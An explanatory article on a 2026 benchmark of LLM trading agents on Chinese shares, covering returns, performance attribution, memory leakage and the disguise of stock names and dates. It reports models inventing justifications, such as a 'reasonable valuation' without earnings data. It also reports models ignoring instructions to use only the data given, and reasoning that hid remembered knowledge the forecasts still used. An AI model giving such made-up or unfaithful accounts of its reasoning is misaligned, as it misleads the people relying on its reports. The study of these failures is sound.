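# Can AI models pick stocks? The Tsinghua trading study of 2026 and the evidence around it

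## The study, the commentary and the basic ideas

Large language models (LLMs), such as GPT, Claude and Qwen, are AI systems trained on vast amounts of text that answer in text. Because LLMs can also read tables of figures and issue instructions to other software, researchers have tested them as stock traders and have since argued about what the results mean. In May 2026 Zhu and colleagues published *From Knowing to Doing*, in which ten LLMs traded Chinese shares in a simulation running from 1 January 2024 to 10 April 2026. The simulation hid the companies' identities and the date from the models. The team named its test KTD-Fin, short for Knowing-To-Doing Financial Benchmark.

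Joachim Klement brought the study to a wider audience on 14 October 2026, when he summarised it in his investment newsletter under the title *AI cannot pick stocks*. That title is stronger than the conclusion of Zhu and colleagues, who reported limited evidence of lasting skill at choosing stocks. They tested ten models in one market, and the models worked from past prices and trading volumes without any news.

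The authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, two other universities and two companies, StepFun and FinStep. StepFun is a Chinese start-up that builds LLMs. It raised more than 5 billion yuan (about $717 million) in January 2026, according to Caixin's *StepFun Raises $717 Million, Outpacing Newly Listed AI Rivals* (2026). FinStep sells language models and AI agents to finance and media businesses. The author list includes a Daxin Jiang of StepFun, and KrASIA's *As AI consolidates, what makes StepFun worth a RMB 5 billion raise?* gives the same name for the company's chief executive. StepFun had an obvious reason to want a good score, because it helped to design a test that included its own model, Step-3.5-Flash. That model was one of the nine whose stock picking came out negative.

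Klement is an investment strategist in London. His Reuters column of March 2026, *Investors can still outwit AI, but only if they're unpredictable*, gives his employer as the investment bank Panmure Liberum. The bank's staff page, *Joachim Klement*, lists more than 20 years in the industry, including a period as head of equity strategy at a major Swiss private bank. On his newsletter's page *Why subscribe?*, he notes that the posts are his own opinion and not necessarily Panmure Liberum's.

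Klement was already doubtful about AI as a stock picker in his March column. He described work by Lauren Cohen of Harvard Business School and collaborators, who trained an AI system to predict what US fund managers would buy, sell or hold. The system predicted 71% of the trades correctly, but the managers had earned most of their excess return on the other 29%. He also cited an experiment by Pietro Bini of Boston University and colleagues, in which LLMs avoided common human errors on questions that a formula can answer but repeated them on questions that require judgment. Klement acknowledged that the human advantage might not last.

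### Klement's argument

An LLM only produces text. To trade, it needs a program that reports what the account holds, lets the model look up market data, and turns the model's replies into buy and sell orders. The model and the program together make up an LLM trading agent. In KTD-Fin, each agent ran its own portfolio with no person approving the trades.

The agents traded in a backtest, a simulation that goes through a past period day by day. On each day, the program gives the agent only data from before that day, takes its orders and calculates what they would have earned. Investors have long used backtests to try out trading rules because they can simulate years of trading in hours or days without risking money.

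Klement starts with the problem that an LLM may already have read about the period it is tested on. Hiding the later data is enough to keep the test fair for an ordinary trading rule, but it doesn't remove what an LLM learned in training. A model's training data ends at a date called its training cutoff, and a model with a cutoff at the end of 2025 may have absorbed two years of market reports on 2024 and 2025. If that model trades through 2024 in a test, it will indirectly "know the future", as Klement puts it. This is usually called memory leakage.

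The finance researchers Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu point out that, for dates before a model's training cutoff, an outsider can't tell a correct forecast from a recollection. If a model has memorised past values of the S&P 500, the index of large US companies, asking it to "forecast" one of those values doesn't test its ability to forecast.

As evidence that the problem matters in practice, Klement points to his earlier note on inflation, which is based on *ChatMacro* (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco working paper by Alam, Boyle and colleagues. They obtained forecasts of US inflation from ChatGPT in two ways. When prompts placed the model at a past date and asked it to forecast from there, its accuracy was comparable to that of existing benchmarks. When they collected forecasts in real time, before anyone knew the answer, the forecasts were "largely inaccurate and stale". One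 would expect this pattern if memory had been helping with the past dates. The result is a good reason to distrust backtests, but it concerns one model family and one economic series, so it is a poor guide to how LLMs would do with shares.

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues replaced the stocks' names with aliases and the dates with day numbers. The model still had what it had learned about 2024, but not the labels that would connect a column of prices to a company in its training data. Klement calls this technique the real reason for the research and assumes that it worked.

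Even without that help, some of the agents made a lot of money. Klement, like the study, compares them with the CSI 300, an index of 300 large A-shares, which are shares of mainland Chinese companies that trade in yuan on the mainland's exchanges. The index returned 36.9% over the period, and five of the ten models beat it. Qwen 3.6 Plus, from the Chinese company Alibaba, returned 85.3%, while Kimi, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, lost 24.2%.

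Klement's title rests on how the researchers split each portfolio's return into a part due to the market, a part due to the type of stock the agent favoured, and a remainder due to the particular companies it chose, called the selection alpha. Klement calls this "the usual Barra performance attribution", after the firm whose risk models made the method standard among fund managers. Over the whole period, the selection alpha was 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, made by the US company Anthropic, and negative for the other nine models. Klement singles out Gemini, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi as catastrophically negative. By this measure, none of Qwen's 85.3% came from its choice of companies.

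In his post, Klement wrongly describes the exercise as a 16-month test. It ran from 1 January 2024 to 10 April 2026, which is a little over 27 months, or 548 trading days. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, but it makes the annual return look much higher. A return of 85.3% is about 59% a year over 16 months but about 31% a year over the actual period, compared with roughly 15% a year for the index.

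### What it means to pick stocks

An index such as the CSI 300 tracks the combined value of a fixed list of companies, giving bigger ones more weight. Anyone can earn close to its return, without judging any company, by buying a fund that holds everything on the list. Investors therefore compare a stock picker's return with the index's rather than with zero, so a gain of 20% is a poor result in a year when the index gained 30%.

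Beating the index still does not show that someone chose good companies. For example, a hypothetical investor puts 3,000 yuan into each of three companies, 9,000 yuan in all. Over the next year the first rises 30%, the second 12% and the third 6%, so the portfolio gains 1,440 yuan, or 16%. The index rises 10% in the same year, so the same 9,000 yuan in an index fund would have gained 900 yuan, which puts the investor 540 yuan ahead.

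Now suppose that the share prices of all three companies had risen steeply in the year before the investor bought them. Stocks like that tend to rise and fall as a group. A measurable trait of this kind is called a style factor. Recent price rise, which investors call momentum, is among the best known, and another is volatility, which is how sharply a price swings from day to day. A portfolio's exposure to a factor is how strongly it leans toward that trait. The investor's result should therefore also be compared with how other recent risers did that year. If they gained 18% on average, the investor picked the right style but did worse within it than a random handful would have been expected to do. If they gained only 13%, the choice of companies within that style added to the return.

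| Source of the gain | Recent risers gained 18% | Recent risers gained 13% |
|---|---|---|
| Market (index up 10%) | +900 yuan | +900 yuan |
| Style (recent risers against the index) | +720 yuan | +270 yuan |
| Choice of companies (selection alpha) | −180 yuan | +270 yuan |
| Total | +1,440 yuan | +1,440 yuan |

The investor's bank balance is the same in both columns, but the columns differ in the reason to expect the result again and in what the investor's judgment is worth to somebody else. An index fund provides the market return at very low cost. Much the same is true of the return from a style, since a fund can follow a rule like "hold the stocks that rose most last year" without judging individual companies. A client would need a skilled picker only for the return in the third line.

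This way of counting reflects a choice to leave out skill at picking styles. An investor might favour recent risers on purpose, having worked out that they were about to do well, which is a different skill from telling a good company from a bad one. Klement passes over this when he calls the agents' style exposures "accidental". Selection alpha also includes anything that the market and the listed styles fail to explain, such as luck. With three companies and one year, 270 yuan could easily be luck. A positive alpha has to persist over a long period or many separate bets before it is good evidence of skill.

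### Why beating the market is hard

Part of the difficulty is that active investors as a group must earn the market return before costs, however clever they are. Suppose a stock market worth 100 billion yuan gains 10% in a year, or 10 billion. Index investors hold 40 billion of it, spread across every company in proportion to size, so they gain 10%, or 4 billion. The other 6 billion goes to the active investors, who hold the remaining 60 billion, so they also gain 10%. If half of their money earns 14%, the other half must earn 6%.

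After costs, active investors as a group earn less than the market. They pay for research and for each trade, and if that comes to 1% of their money in a year when the market returns 10%, they keep 9% on average, while index investors keep almost all of the 10%. Picking stocks well therefore means doing better than other active investors by enough to cover these costs.

The arithmetic applies to all the investors in a real market, but not to ten simulated agents whose orders moved no prices and took no money from anybody. All ten could in principle have beaten the CSI 300. Five of them did, but that is not very informative, because ten randomly chosen portfolios would also have ended up scattered around the index, some well above it and some well below.

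The other part of the difficulty is that prices already contain a lot of information. Booth (2026), in *AI may change the world. It just won't change how you invest*, gives the standard account. People won't buy a stock if its price is too high or sell it if its price is too low. Because millions of these decisions are made every day, the price settles at a reasonable level and quickly reflects new information. Someone who reads in the morning that a company has won a large contract will usually find that the price has already gone up. US stocks have returned about 10% a year on average over the past century, and Booth sees no compelling evidence that professional managers can reliably beat that by picking stocks. He founded a fund company built around this view, so he is not neutral, but the view is mainstream in financial economics.

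The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that this position undermines itself when taken to the limit. If prices always reflected all information, nobody could earn anything by finding it, so nobody would bother, and prices would stop reflecting it. As an article from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, restates their argument, prices cannot fully reflect information that is costly to obtain, because the people who obtain it must be paid for doing so. Some room for skilled stock pickers should always remain, mostly where information is expensive or hard to interpret.

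LLMs make it much cheaper to process information, but they do so for everybody with access to the same models, so none of those traders gains an advantage over the others. According to the CFA Institute article, lasting advantages are likely to come increasingly from things such as proprietary data and institutional knowledge, and less from access to a model. The KTD-Fin agents had nothing of that sort. They worked from past prices and trading volumes, which are about the cheapest information in the market and which every serious trader of A-shares already has.

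## How the trading experiment was run

Zhu and colleagues gave each agent 1,000,000 yuan in cash, roughly $140,000, and let it buy any stock in the CSI 300. An agent could put everything into one company, spread its money across all 300, or stay in cash. It couldn't sell short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. An agent that thought poorly of a company could therefore only avoid its shares, which gains little. If a company makes up 0.3% of the index and its shares become worthless, an investor who held the rest of the index ends up only about 0.3% ahead of it.

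The simulator followed the rules of the mainland exchanges, where an investor can't sell a share until the day after buying it. The exchanges also limit how far a price can move in one day, to 10% for most large companies and to 20% on ChiNext and STAR, two boards for younger and more technology-heavy companies. The simulator used slightly lower thresholds, 9.5% and 19.5%, and rejected any order to buy a stock that had risen by at least that much at the open. In the real market, such a stock has many buyers and hardly any sellers. Without this rule, an agent that chased rising stocks could have made purchases that a real trader would have struggled to make.

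Orders went through at the next day's opening price, so an agent that saw Monday's closing prices couldn't trade at them. The simulator charged 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales, with a minimum of 5 yuan. Buying shares for 100,000 yuan and later selling them at the same price therefore cost 200 yuan, or 0.2%. At that rate, an agent that replaced its whole portfolio once a month would lose about 2.4% a year to costs, and one that did so every week would lose about 10%. The orders didn't move prices in the simulation, but this hardly matters for a million yuan invested in some of China's largest companies.

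Most of these rules come from Qlib, the free software platform for investing by statistical rules on which the simulator is built. Microsoft's *QLib Documentation* (2025) describes a setting for the Chinese market that fixes price limits, the smallest order and similar details. Qlib's sample configurations use the same trading costs and 9.5% limit, though they fill orders at the closing price. Zhu and colleagues therefore probably didn't tune the costs to make the LLMs look good or bad.

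### Prices without news

For each stock, the agents could see past daily opening, highest, lowest and closing prices, trading volume, and measures computed from these figures. Typical measures were the rise over the past 20 days, the volatility, and the drawdown (the fall from an earlier peak). The agents could also see the market index and the state of their own account. They had no news, company financial statements, analyst reports or economic statistics.

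The agents had only the information that a price chart shows, although Klement describes the study as an assessment of how well the models use "public information" to pick stocks. The agents did not have companies' annual and quarterly accounts, announcements to the exchange, newspaper coverage or competitors' reports, which are also public.

This rules out most of what fund managers mean by stock picking. A share price of 40 yuan is low if the company earns 8 yuan per share and high if it earns half a yuan, and an agent can't tell which from the price alone. The agents also had no information about whether a company's debts were growing or a new product was selling well. Because the study hid the names, they couldn't tell whether a column of figures belonged to a bank or a distillery. They could use only technical analysis, which means trying to predict prices from past prices and volumes.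 Some investors make a living from it, but most of them use computers to search many years of data for patterns.

Step-3.5-Flash sometimes invented facts it had not been given. In a run that hid the names but showed the real dates, its stated reasons for one purchase included "the current valuation is reasonable", although it had no earnings figures from which to judge this.

The agents had instructions to check the dates on anything from news, announcement or search tools, but they had no such tools. Zhu and colleagues plan to add news, company filings and economic data in a later version.

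The models also couldn't write and run programs. A model couldn't, for example, use ten years of prices to test whether stocks tend to fall back after a sharp overnight jump, or fit a statistical model to those prices. It had to rely on its general knowledge and the figures it had looked up that day. This kind of testing is most of the work for an investor who uses only prices, and writing the code for it is one of the things LLMs do best. An LLM that could build and test its own trading rules would trade very differently from the agents in KTD-Fin, and might do better or worse.

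The agents also had no record of why they had made earlier trades. The daily message listed an agent's holdings, its cash and the outcome of its previous orders, so an agent could see that it was losing money on a stock but not why it had bought it.

### A day of trading

In the version of the test that produced the headline results, the model had six research tools. It could use them in any order, up to 99 times a day.

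| Tool | What the model gets back |
|---|---|
| Market context | The market index and the calendar |
| Candidate screen | Stocks ranked by a measure of the model's choice |
| Stock snapshot | One stock's past prices and volumes, with the computed measures |
| Comparison | Several stocks side by side |
| Portfolio state | Holdings, cash, and shares that can't be sold until tomorrow |
| Risk check | Any rules that a draft list of orders would break |

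Zhu and colleagues print part of the record from the first day of a run by Step-3.5-Flash. The model began by retrieving the market context, which showed that it was day 0, that the data ended on day −3 (which would fit a Monday after a weekend) and that 300 stocks were available. It then used the screen to find the 15 stocks that had risen most over the past 20 days and compared candidates side by side.

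Next, the model drafted a list of purchases and sent it to the risk check. The draft put 10% of the portfolio into a stock with the alias asset_0001, with a confidence of 0.85, because that stock had risen the most over 20 days, by 33.6%. It put another 10% into asset_0002, with a confidence of 0.82, because that stock had gained 22.1% in five days and 9.96% in the last day alone. The risk check found no violations, and the model submitted its orders. In its overall explanation, the model wrote that stocks with high momentum and low volatility dominated, and that it would build positions in five stocks and keep some cash.

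The model's research amounted to sorting the stocks by how much they had just risen and buying from the top of the list. The remark about low volatility is odd, since the portfolio included a stock that had just jumped almost 10% in a day. This is only one day from one model, and other models may have looked further, but the tools gave them little more to look at.

The agents had to give a reason and a confidence between 0 and 1 with each order. When scoring the agents, Zhu and colleagues treated the confidence as the probability that the stock's next return would be positive. On that reading, Step-3.5-Flash gave asset_0001 an 85% chance of going up. Over a period as short as a day, the true chance for almost any stock is close to 50%.

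If the model's reply didn't fit the required format, the program sent it back with an explanation, at most twice. If the reply was still unusable, the agent left its portfolio unchanged. Three runs of one model through the whole period took 24 to 72 hours. If the agent made a decision every trading day and the runs were done one after another, each decision took about one to three minutes.

The instructions let the model choose between holding one to three stocks and holding a broad spread, or stay in cash if it found no advantage anywhere. Some of the reasons Step-3.5-Flash wrote mention a limit of 10% per stock, which is not in the headline settings. Either these examples come from runs with a different rule or the model hallucinated the limit. The stated goal was to maximise the "overall benchmark score", and the daily message showed the model's return so far next to that of the CSI 300.

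That goal doesn't mention selection alpha, and the daily message reported only total returns, so an agent that made money by holding a group of rising stocks was following its instructions. A human fund manager whose client pays for stock picking would know to look for the best company within each group. The models might have traded differently if they had been given that goal, although prices alone probably wouldn't have been enough to achieve it.

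### The three decision modes

Zhu and colleagues called the set-up with the six tools open-research, and they also built two simpler modes. In fixed-candidate mode, the model had no tools. It received a list of stocks with their figures and could buy only from that list, which tested how well it chose among stocks that someone else had found. In memory-only mode, the model received the stocks' identifiers and the state of its account but no prices or other market data, so it had to base any purchase on what it had already learned about the companies.

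The main ranking of the ten models comes from open-research mode with names and dates hidden. Only Step-3.5-Flash was tested in every combination of decision mode and hidden information. Zhu and colleagues explain that testing all ten models this way would have taken too much computing. Any comparison between the three modes therefore rests on StepFun's own model alone. It came sixth of ten by return, so it was at least not an extreme case.

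### The models and their runs

Seven of the ten LLMs are Chinese: Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0, MiniMax-M2.7, StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6. The three American models are OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All ten traded through the whole period, which Zhu and colleagues call the long window.

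Zhu and colleagues ran each model through the long window three times with different seeds. A seed is a setting that is varied between runs so that the spread of results gives some idea of the role of chance. They also set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly each word is chosen, to zero. Even then, a hosted model can answer the same question slightly differently from one run to the next. A different purchase on the first day changes the account that the model sees on the second, so two runs can drift far apart over 548 days.

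Three runs is a small sample for measuring that drift. All three also cover the same 27 months of the same market, so they can't show how a model would have done in another period. If high-momentum stocks did well in those months, every run of a model that tends to buy them would benefit.

The ten short windows, of about 43 trading days each, partly address this. Zhu and colleagues chose them to cover different market conditions and used them for side experiments, such as comparing runs with visible names to runs with hidden ones. They ran that comparison on Step-3.5-Flash, GPT-5.5, Doubao-Seed-2.0 and Claude Opus 4.7, again with three seeds. Two months is too short to measure skill, but it can be enough to show whether changing the set-up affects how a model trades.

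Newer models have since succeeded all three American models. Claude Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April 2026, six days after the end of the simulated period, and then ranked third of 176 models on a general index of AI capability. It has since fallen to 30th of 240, according to *Claude Opus 4.7*, a page by Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the index. The current model in the same line is Opus 5.5, announced on 22 September in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced version 5.2 of a more powerful line on 9 November. As of December 2026, OpenAI's strongest public model is GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google has moved on to Gemini 4.

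Some of the progress since then has been in work that KTD-Fin doesn't test. In one of Anthropic's tests, models wrote research reports on company results, and every figure and quotation was checked. Of Opus 5.5's 18 reports, 16 met the standard, while Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 both failed, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *Anthropic深夜放大招* (2026). This skill would help a stock picker who reads company accounts, but KTD-Fin doesn't provide any, so such results are a poor guide to how the new models would score in it.

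### The trained factor models

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues also ran eighteen trained factor models in the same market. These conventional machine-learning models learn from many past cases how a stock's recent figures relate to its later return, then use that to rank today's stocks. They can't read or write text. The simplest is a linear formula, which adds up a stock's figures with fixed weights. Others, such as LightGBM and XGBoost, combine many decision trees, and most of the rest are neural networks.

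Zhu and colleagues trained the models on prices up to the end of 2022 and checked them on data from 2023, so none of the models had seen any of the test period. They say in one place that the training data starts in 2008 and in another that it starts in 2015. The test is fair either way, but anyone repeating it needs to know whether to train on fifteen years of prices or eight.

The eighteen trained factor models only ranked the stocks. For each model, the same fixed rule then bought the 20 stocks with the highest scores and skipped trades too small to justify their cost. Differences between the factor models' results therefore come from their rankings. Each LLM had to decide which stocks to buy, how much of each to hold and how often to trade. An LLM that did worse than a factor model may have ranked the stocks badly, or it may have ranked them well and lost the advantage by trading too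 much.

The team took the settings for the eighteen models unchanged from Qlib's published configurations for the CSI 300, so it could not adjust the models until they beat the LLMs. It also means that the LLMs were compared with methods other people had already developed for this market. In Microsoft's introduction to Qlib, a LightGBM model beats its benchmark by about 10% a year after costs in a backtest on Chinese stocks. With eighteen such models, the best result is probably partly luck, so it is fairer to compare the LLMs with a typical model than with the best one.

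## Whether the models remembered the market

Zhu and colleagues controlled the training data for the eighteen factor models but not for the LLMs. For StepFun's own model, only the last of the ten short windows, which began on 2 February 2026, fell entirely after the training cutoff. The model may have read about how the market moved before then.

### What LLMs remember about prices

The clearest evidence that LLMs remember financial data comes from asking them for it. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for figures such as the US unemployment rate in a given month, giving it only the name of the series and the date. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. Its unemployment figures were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for months before the cutoff and 0.26 points for months after it. The later figures were still fairly close because unemployment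 moves slowly. The average error for GDP growth rose from 0.15 points to 0.95. The model also gave the exact closing level of the S&P 500 on some dates and remembered the prices of individual shares, especially those of prominent companies in recent years.

A model can have an unfair advantage in a backtest without recalling exact prices. It may be unable to recall a company's share price in March 2024 but still have learned that the company went on to have a very good year. Lopez-Lira and colleagues recount an example of this looser kind of memory from Sarkar and Vafa, who found that Llama models listed COVID-19 among the risks that companies faced before the pandemic. Such memory is hard to test for. A model that recalls a price has clearly memorised it, but one that fails to might have succeeded if the question had been worded differently.

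Most of this research uses American data. Zhu and colleagues don't report asking their ten models what they remembered about Chinese shares, so it isn't clear how much they remembered. They could have remembered quite a lot, since *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found that a recent OpenAI model could recall a good deal about the price movements of large US stocks in 2022.

### Keeping memory out of a test

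The simplest remedy is to test a model only on days after its training cutoff. *Time Travel is Cheating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) did this with a system called DeepFund, in which nine LLMs each traded $100,000 of simulated money on live prices and news from 17 March to 17 April 2025. Only xAI's Grok 3 mini made money, gaining 1.1% while the S&P 500 fell 6.9%. Six of the other eight lost less than the index.

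This approach allows only a very short test. DeepFund covered 24 trading days and five stocks, the largest holdings of Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway. That is far too little data to separate skill from luck. A longer test means waiting, and the models are out of date by the time a year of clean data has built up. Models are also difficult to compare fairly, because the training data of one released six months later may include days that came after an earlier model's training ended.

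Researchers also have to know when a model's training data ends. Li, Shi and colleagues could find no published cutoff for three of their nine models. *HindsightBench* (2026), an audit of 15 models from seven vendors, instead uses each model's answers to estimate when its knowledge actually ends.

A much easier remedy is to tell the model to ignore what it knows about later events. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for later quarters up to its actual training cutoff, but only 40% of the time for quarters after that cutoff.

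Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested the same idea with nine models on 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Some questions had been settled before the models' training cutoffs and others afterwards. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap between them.

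To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li, Wang and colleagues looked at questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, after the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 but largely before that of DeepSeek-V3.2. They scored forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions whose answers neither could have known. The most plausible explanation is that DeepSeek remembered some of the outcomes. *ExAnte* (2025) reports similar trouble stopping models from using knowledge from after a set date on several tasks, including stock prediction.

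Zhu and colleagues cite *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that such instructions fail. *OracleProto* says that telling a model to "pretend not to know" is no substitute for a real limit on its knowledge, but it takes this from the experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues. Its own system uses only questions settled after a model's cutoff and filters what the model finds on the web.

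On 300 questions, four models scored 13 to 16 points higher out of 100 when the search was limited only by date than when another LLM also screened the results for later facts. Part of that difference may come from useful evidence that the screening removed. The KTD-Fin agents weren't affected because they couldn't search the web, but filtering will matter if the team adds news as planned.

The remaining option is to disguise the data, which is difficult with text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from a company's presentation of its results to investors. This left mostly general talk about backlogs, showrooms and advertising, but GPT-4o still worked out that it came from the furniture maker Ethan Allen in the first quarter of 2018. It also identified the company in every disguised presentation by Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

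*Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) describes a trading system for US stocks that hides even the names of subsidiaries and products. Zhu and colleagues had less to hide because their agents saw only prices and volumes. Leaving out news makes KTD-Fin a narrow test of stock picking, but it also makes the disguise of its data more credible.

### The disguise in KTD-Fin

Zhu and colleagues ran StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash with the stocks' names hidden, the dates hidden, both hidden and neither hidden. The last column of the table shows the kind of reason the model gave for its trades at each of these four levels of disguise.

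| Level | Stocks appear as | Dates appear as | From the model's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Real codes | Real dates | The distiller Kweichow Moutai is the "liquor leader" |
| Date-blind | Real codes | Day numbers | The "rare-earth sector" is worth having in a portfolio |
| Stock-blind | Aliases | Real dates | "Fundamental support remains strong" |
| Blinded | Aliases | Day numbers | Up 27.4% in 20 days, with low volatility and a small drawdown |

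The stocks' identities and the dates also have to stay hidden while the agents do research. At the start of a run, the program gives every stock an alias, so Kweichow Moutai might become asset_0006. When the model requests a snapshot of asset_0006, the program looks up the real code, fetches Moutai's prices, and puts the alias and day numbers back into the result before passing it to the model. The alias stays the same for the whole run so that the agent can keep track of what it owns. The program shuffles the aliases before the next run.

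The agents still had some clues. They knew they were trading CSI 300 stocks, and they could see which board each stock was listed on, which they needed to follow the price limits. Every day they also saw how much the CSI 300 had gained since the start of the run. Share prices may have been another clue. Wang's benchmark sets every stock's price to 100 on the first day, but Zhu and colleagues don't mention doing this. If their agents saw actual prices in yuan, they could have recognized Kweichow Moutai by its price of well over 1,000 yuan a share.

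### What the model's reasons reveal

With names and dates shown, Step-3.5-Flash bought the dam operator Yangtze Power as a "defensive utility" and the chip maker SMIC partly on a forecast that the industry would recover. The price data contained no information about what these companies do. With both names and dates hidden, the model wrote only about ranks, returns, volatility and losses. Names mattered more than dates. When Zhu and colleagues hid only the dates, the model still described companies by their industry, but when they hid only the names, it made vague remarks about valuation instead.

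Both modes that supplied prices included an instruction to rely only on the information provided. The model still wrote about liquor and dams, which is further evidence that instructions alone don't stop a model from using what it remembers.

However, the fact that Kweichow Moutai sells liquor isn't information about the future, since every investor in China knew it in January 2024. Zhu and colleagues put more weight on a reason the model gave that mentioned SMIC hitting its upper price limit on 18 October, because they think the model couldn't have got this date from the prices. It probably could have, because in that run it had real dates and could look up daily prices. One of the short windows begins on Monday 21 October 2024, when 18 October was the most recent trading day, so the jump would have been in the latest data available.

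The reasons a model gives are also an unreliable guide to what it used. In the experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, the models trained to reason step by step were told not to mention later events, and 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no such references. Yet their forecasts showed more signs of memory than those of the other models. A KTD-Fin agent that wrote only about 20-day returns could likewise have recognised a stock without mentioning it.

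### Trading from memory alone

In memory-only mode, Step-3.5-Flash received no market data. With real stock codes, it bought some shares and had a median return of −0.16%. When aliases replaced the codes, it kept all its money in cash and earned 0.00%.

The first result shows that a familiar name was enough to make the model trade. It doesn't suggest that the model remembered which stocks would rise, since it lost a little money. The second result is unsurprising, because the model had a list of meaningless labels and permission to do nothing, so staying in cash was the only sensible choice. That result is little evidence of whether the disguise still works once an agent can see a stock's price history.

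In their introduction, Zhu and colleagues describe a similar test in which the model refused to trade in all 25 cases once they hid the names, and they write that it had the same figures as before. That would be surprising if the figures were prices, because the same model traded readily under aliases in both modes that supplied prices. The memory-only instructions in the appendix include no prices, so the introduction probably describes this test imprecisely.

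### Could the models see through the disguise?

Zhu and colleagues tested the disguise on the ten LLMs. For each of 200 combinations of a stock and a date, they showed every model the data that an agent would have received from its tools. The model had to name the stock, with up to five guesses, and the date.

| What the model had to identify | Random guessing | Best of the ten models |
|---|---|---|
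| Stock, first guess | 0.3% | 3.0% (Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Stock, within five guesses | 1.4% | 10.2% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Date, to within seven trading days | 1.9% | 16.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| Stock within five guesses, and date | 0.0% | 1.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The disguise hid the stocks well. A rate of 3.0% is ten times better than chance, but it amounts to about six correct answers out of 200. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the disguise effectively cuts the models off from what they remember about the stocks.

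The dates were less well hidden. GLM-5.1 guessed the date to within seven trading days in about 30 cases, compared with about four expected from random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 14.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 10.5%. Differences this large can't be luck, so the models were presumably recognising market conditions, such as a sharp rise or fall in many stocks at once.

The test may also understate how much an agent could work out, because each case was a single snapshot. An agent in the main experiment saw the same aliases for 548 trading days, along with the running return of the CSI 300. The index rose 24.3% between 9 September and 15 November 2024, in a rally that newspapers around the world reported. An agent that saw the index gain that much in two months had a good chance of guessing the date. If it guessed correctly, it could date every other trading day by counting.

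Two things limited how much memory of the market could help the trading agents. The daily message included no notes from earlier days, so an agent that recognised the date on Monday would have had to work it out again on Tuesday. The trading agents were also not instructed to break the disguise, as the models in the identification test were.

An agent that knew the date would mainly know whether the market was about to rise and which types of stock were about to do well. Gains made that way would mostly appear in the market and style parts of its return, and much less in selection alpha. GLM-5.1 was the best at recognising dates and still lost money over the long window. Qwen3.6-Plus, which earned the most, was unremarkable at recognising either stocks or dates.

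Any memory that leaked through should generally have made the agents look better at picking stocks than they were, yet nine of the ten had negative selection alpha. The gaps in the disguise are a reason to be careful about some agents' high returns, but they do little to weaken the finding that the agents chose stocks badly.

### What the names were worth

If the models had profited much from remembering the market, agents that saw real names and dates should have earned much more than agents that didn't. Zhu and colleagues compared the two conditions for four models in the ten short windows, with research tools available in both. They ran StepFun's model with five seeds and the others with three. The returns are medians for one window, and turnover counts both purchases and sales.

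| Model | Return, names and dates shown | Return, both hidden | Yearly turnover, shown | Yearly turnover, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.15% | −1.43% | 27 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.40% | −1.44% | 21 | 74 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | −2.97% | −4.07% | 31 | 34 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | −2.11% | −1.83% | not reported | not reported |

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Doubao-Seed-2.0 each did about 1 point better when they could see the names and dates, which would add up to a useful gain of roughly 6 points over a year. Step-3.5-Flash did slightly worse. With so few models, the pattern could easily be chance. If the disguise made no difference, three models out of three would still do better with real names one time in eight.

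None of the four models made money in its median window, even when shown everything, while the CSI 300 was almost unchanged in its own median window. A trader who remembered which Chinese stocks were about to rise would have done far better. Either the models remembered little of use about these stocks, or they failed to use what they remembered when trading.

Trading costs explain most of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7. When Zhu and colleagues hid the names and dates, the model's annual turnover rose from 21 to 74 times the value of its portfolio. Trading in the simulator cost about 0.1% of the amount traded, so the extra trading would have cost about 5% a year, or 0.9% over 43 trading days. The whole gap was 1.04 points. GPT-5.5 and Doubao-Seed-2.0 traded only slightly more with names and dates hidden, so costs can't explain their gaps.

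It isn't obvious why Claude traded so much more when names and dates were hidden. It placed no orders on only 2% of days, against 20% when both were shown. Perhaps knowing a company gave it a reason to keep the shares, whereas a ranking by recent returns changes every day. But its turnover was only about 32 in the 27-month run, which also hid names and dates. Other factors clearly affected its trading a lot, so hiding names and dates may explain only part of the increase.

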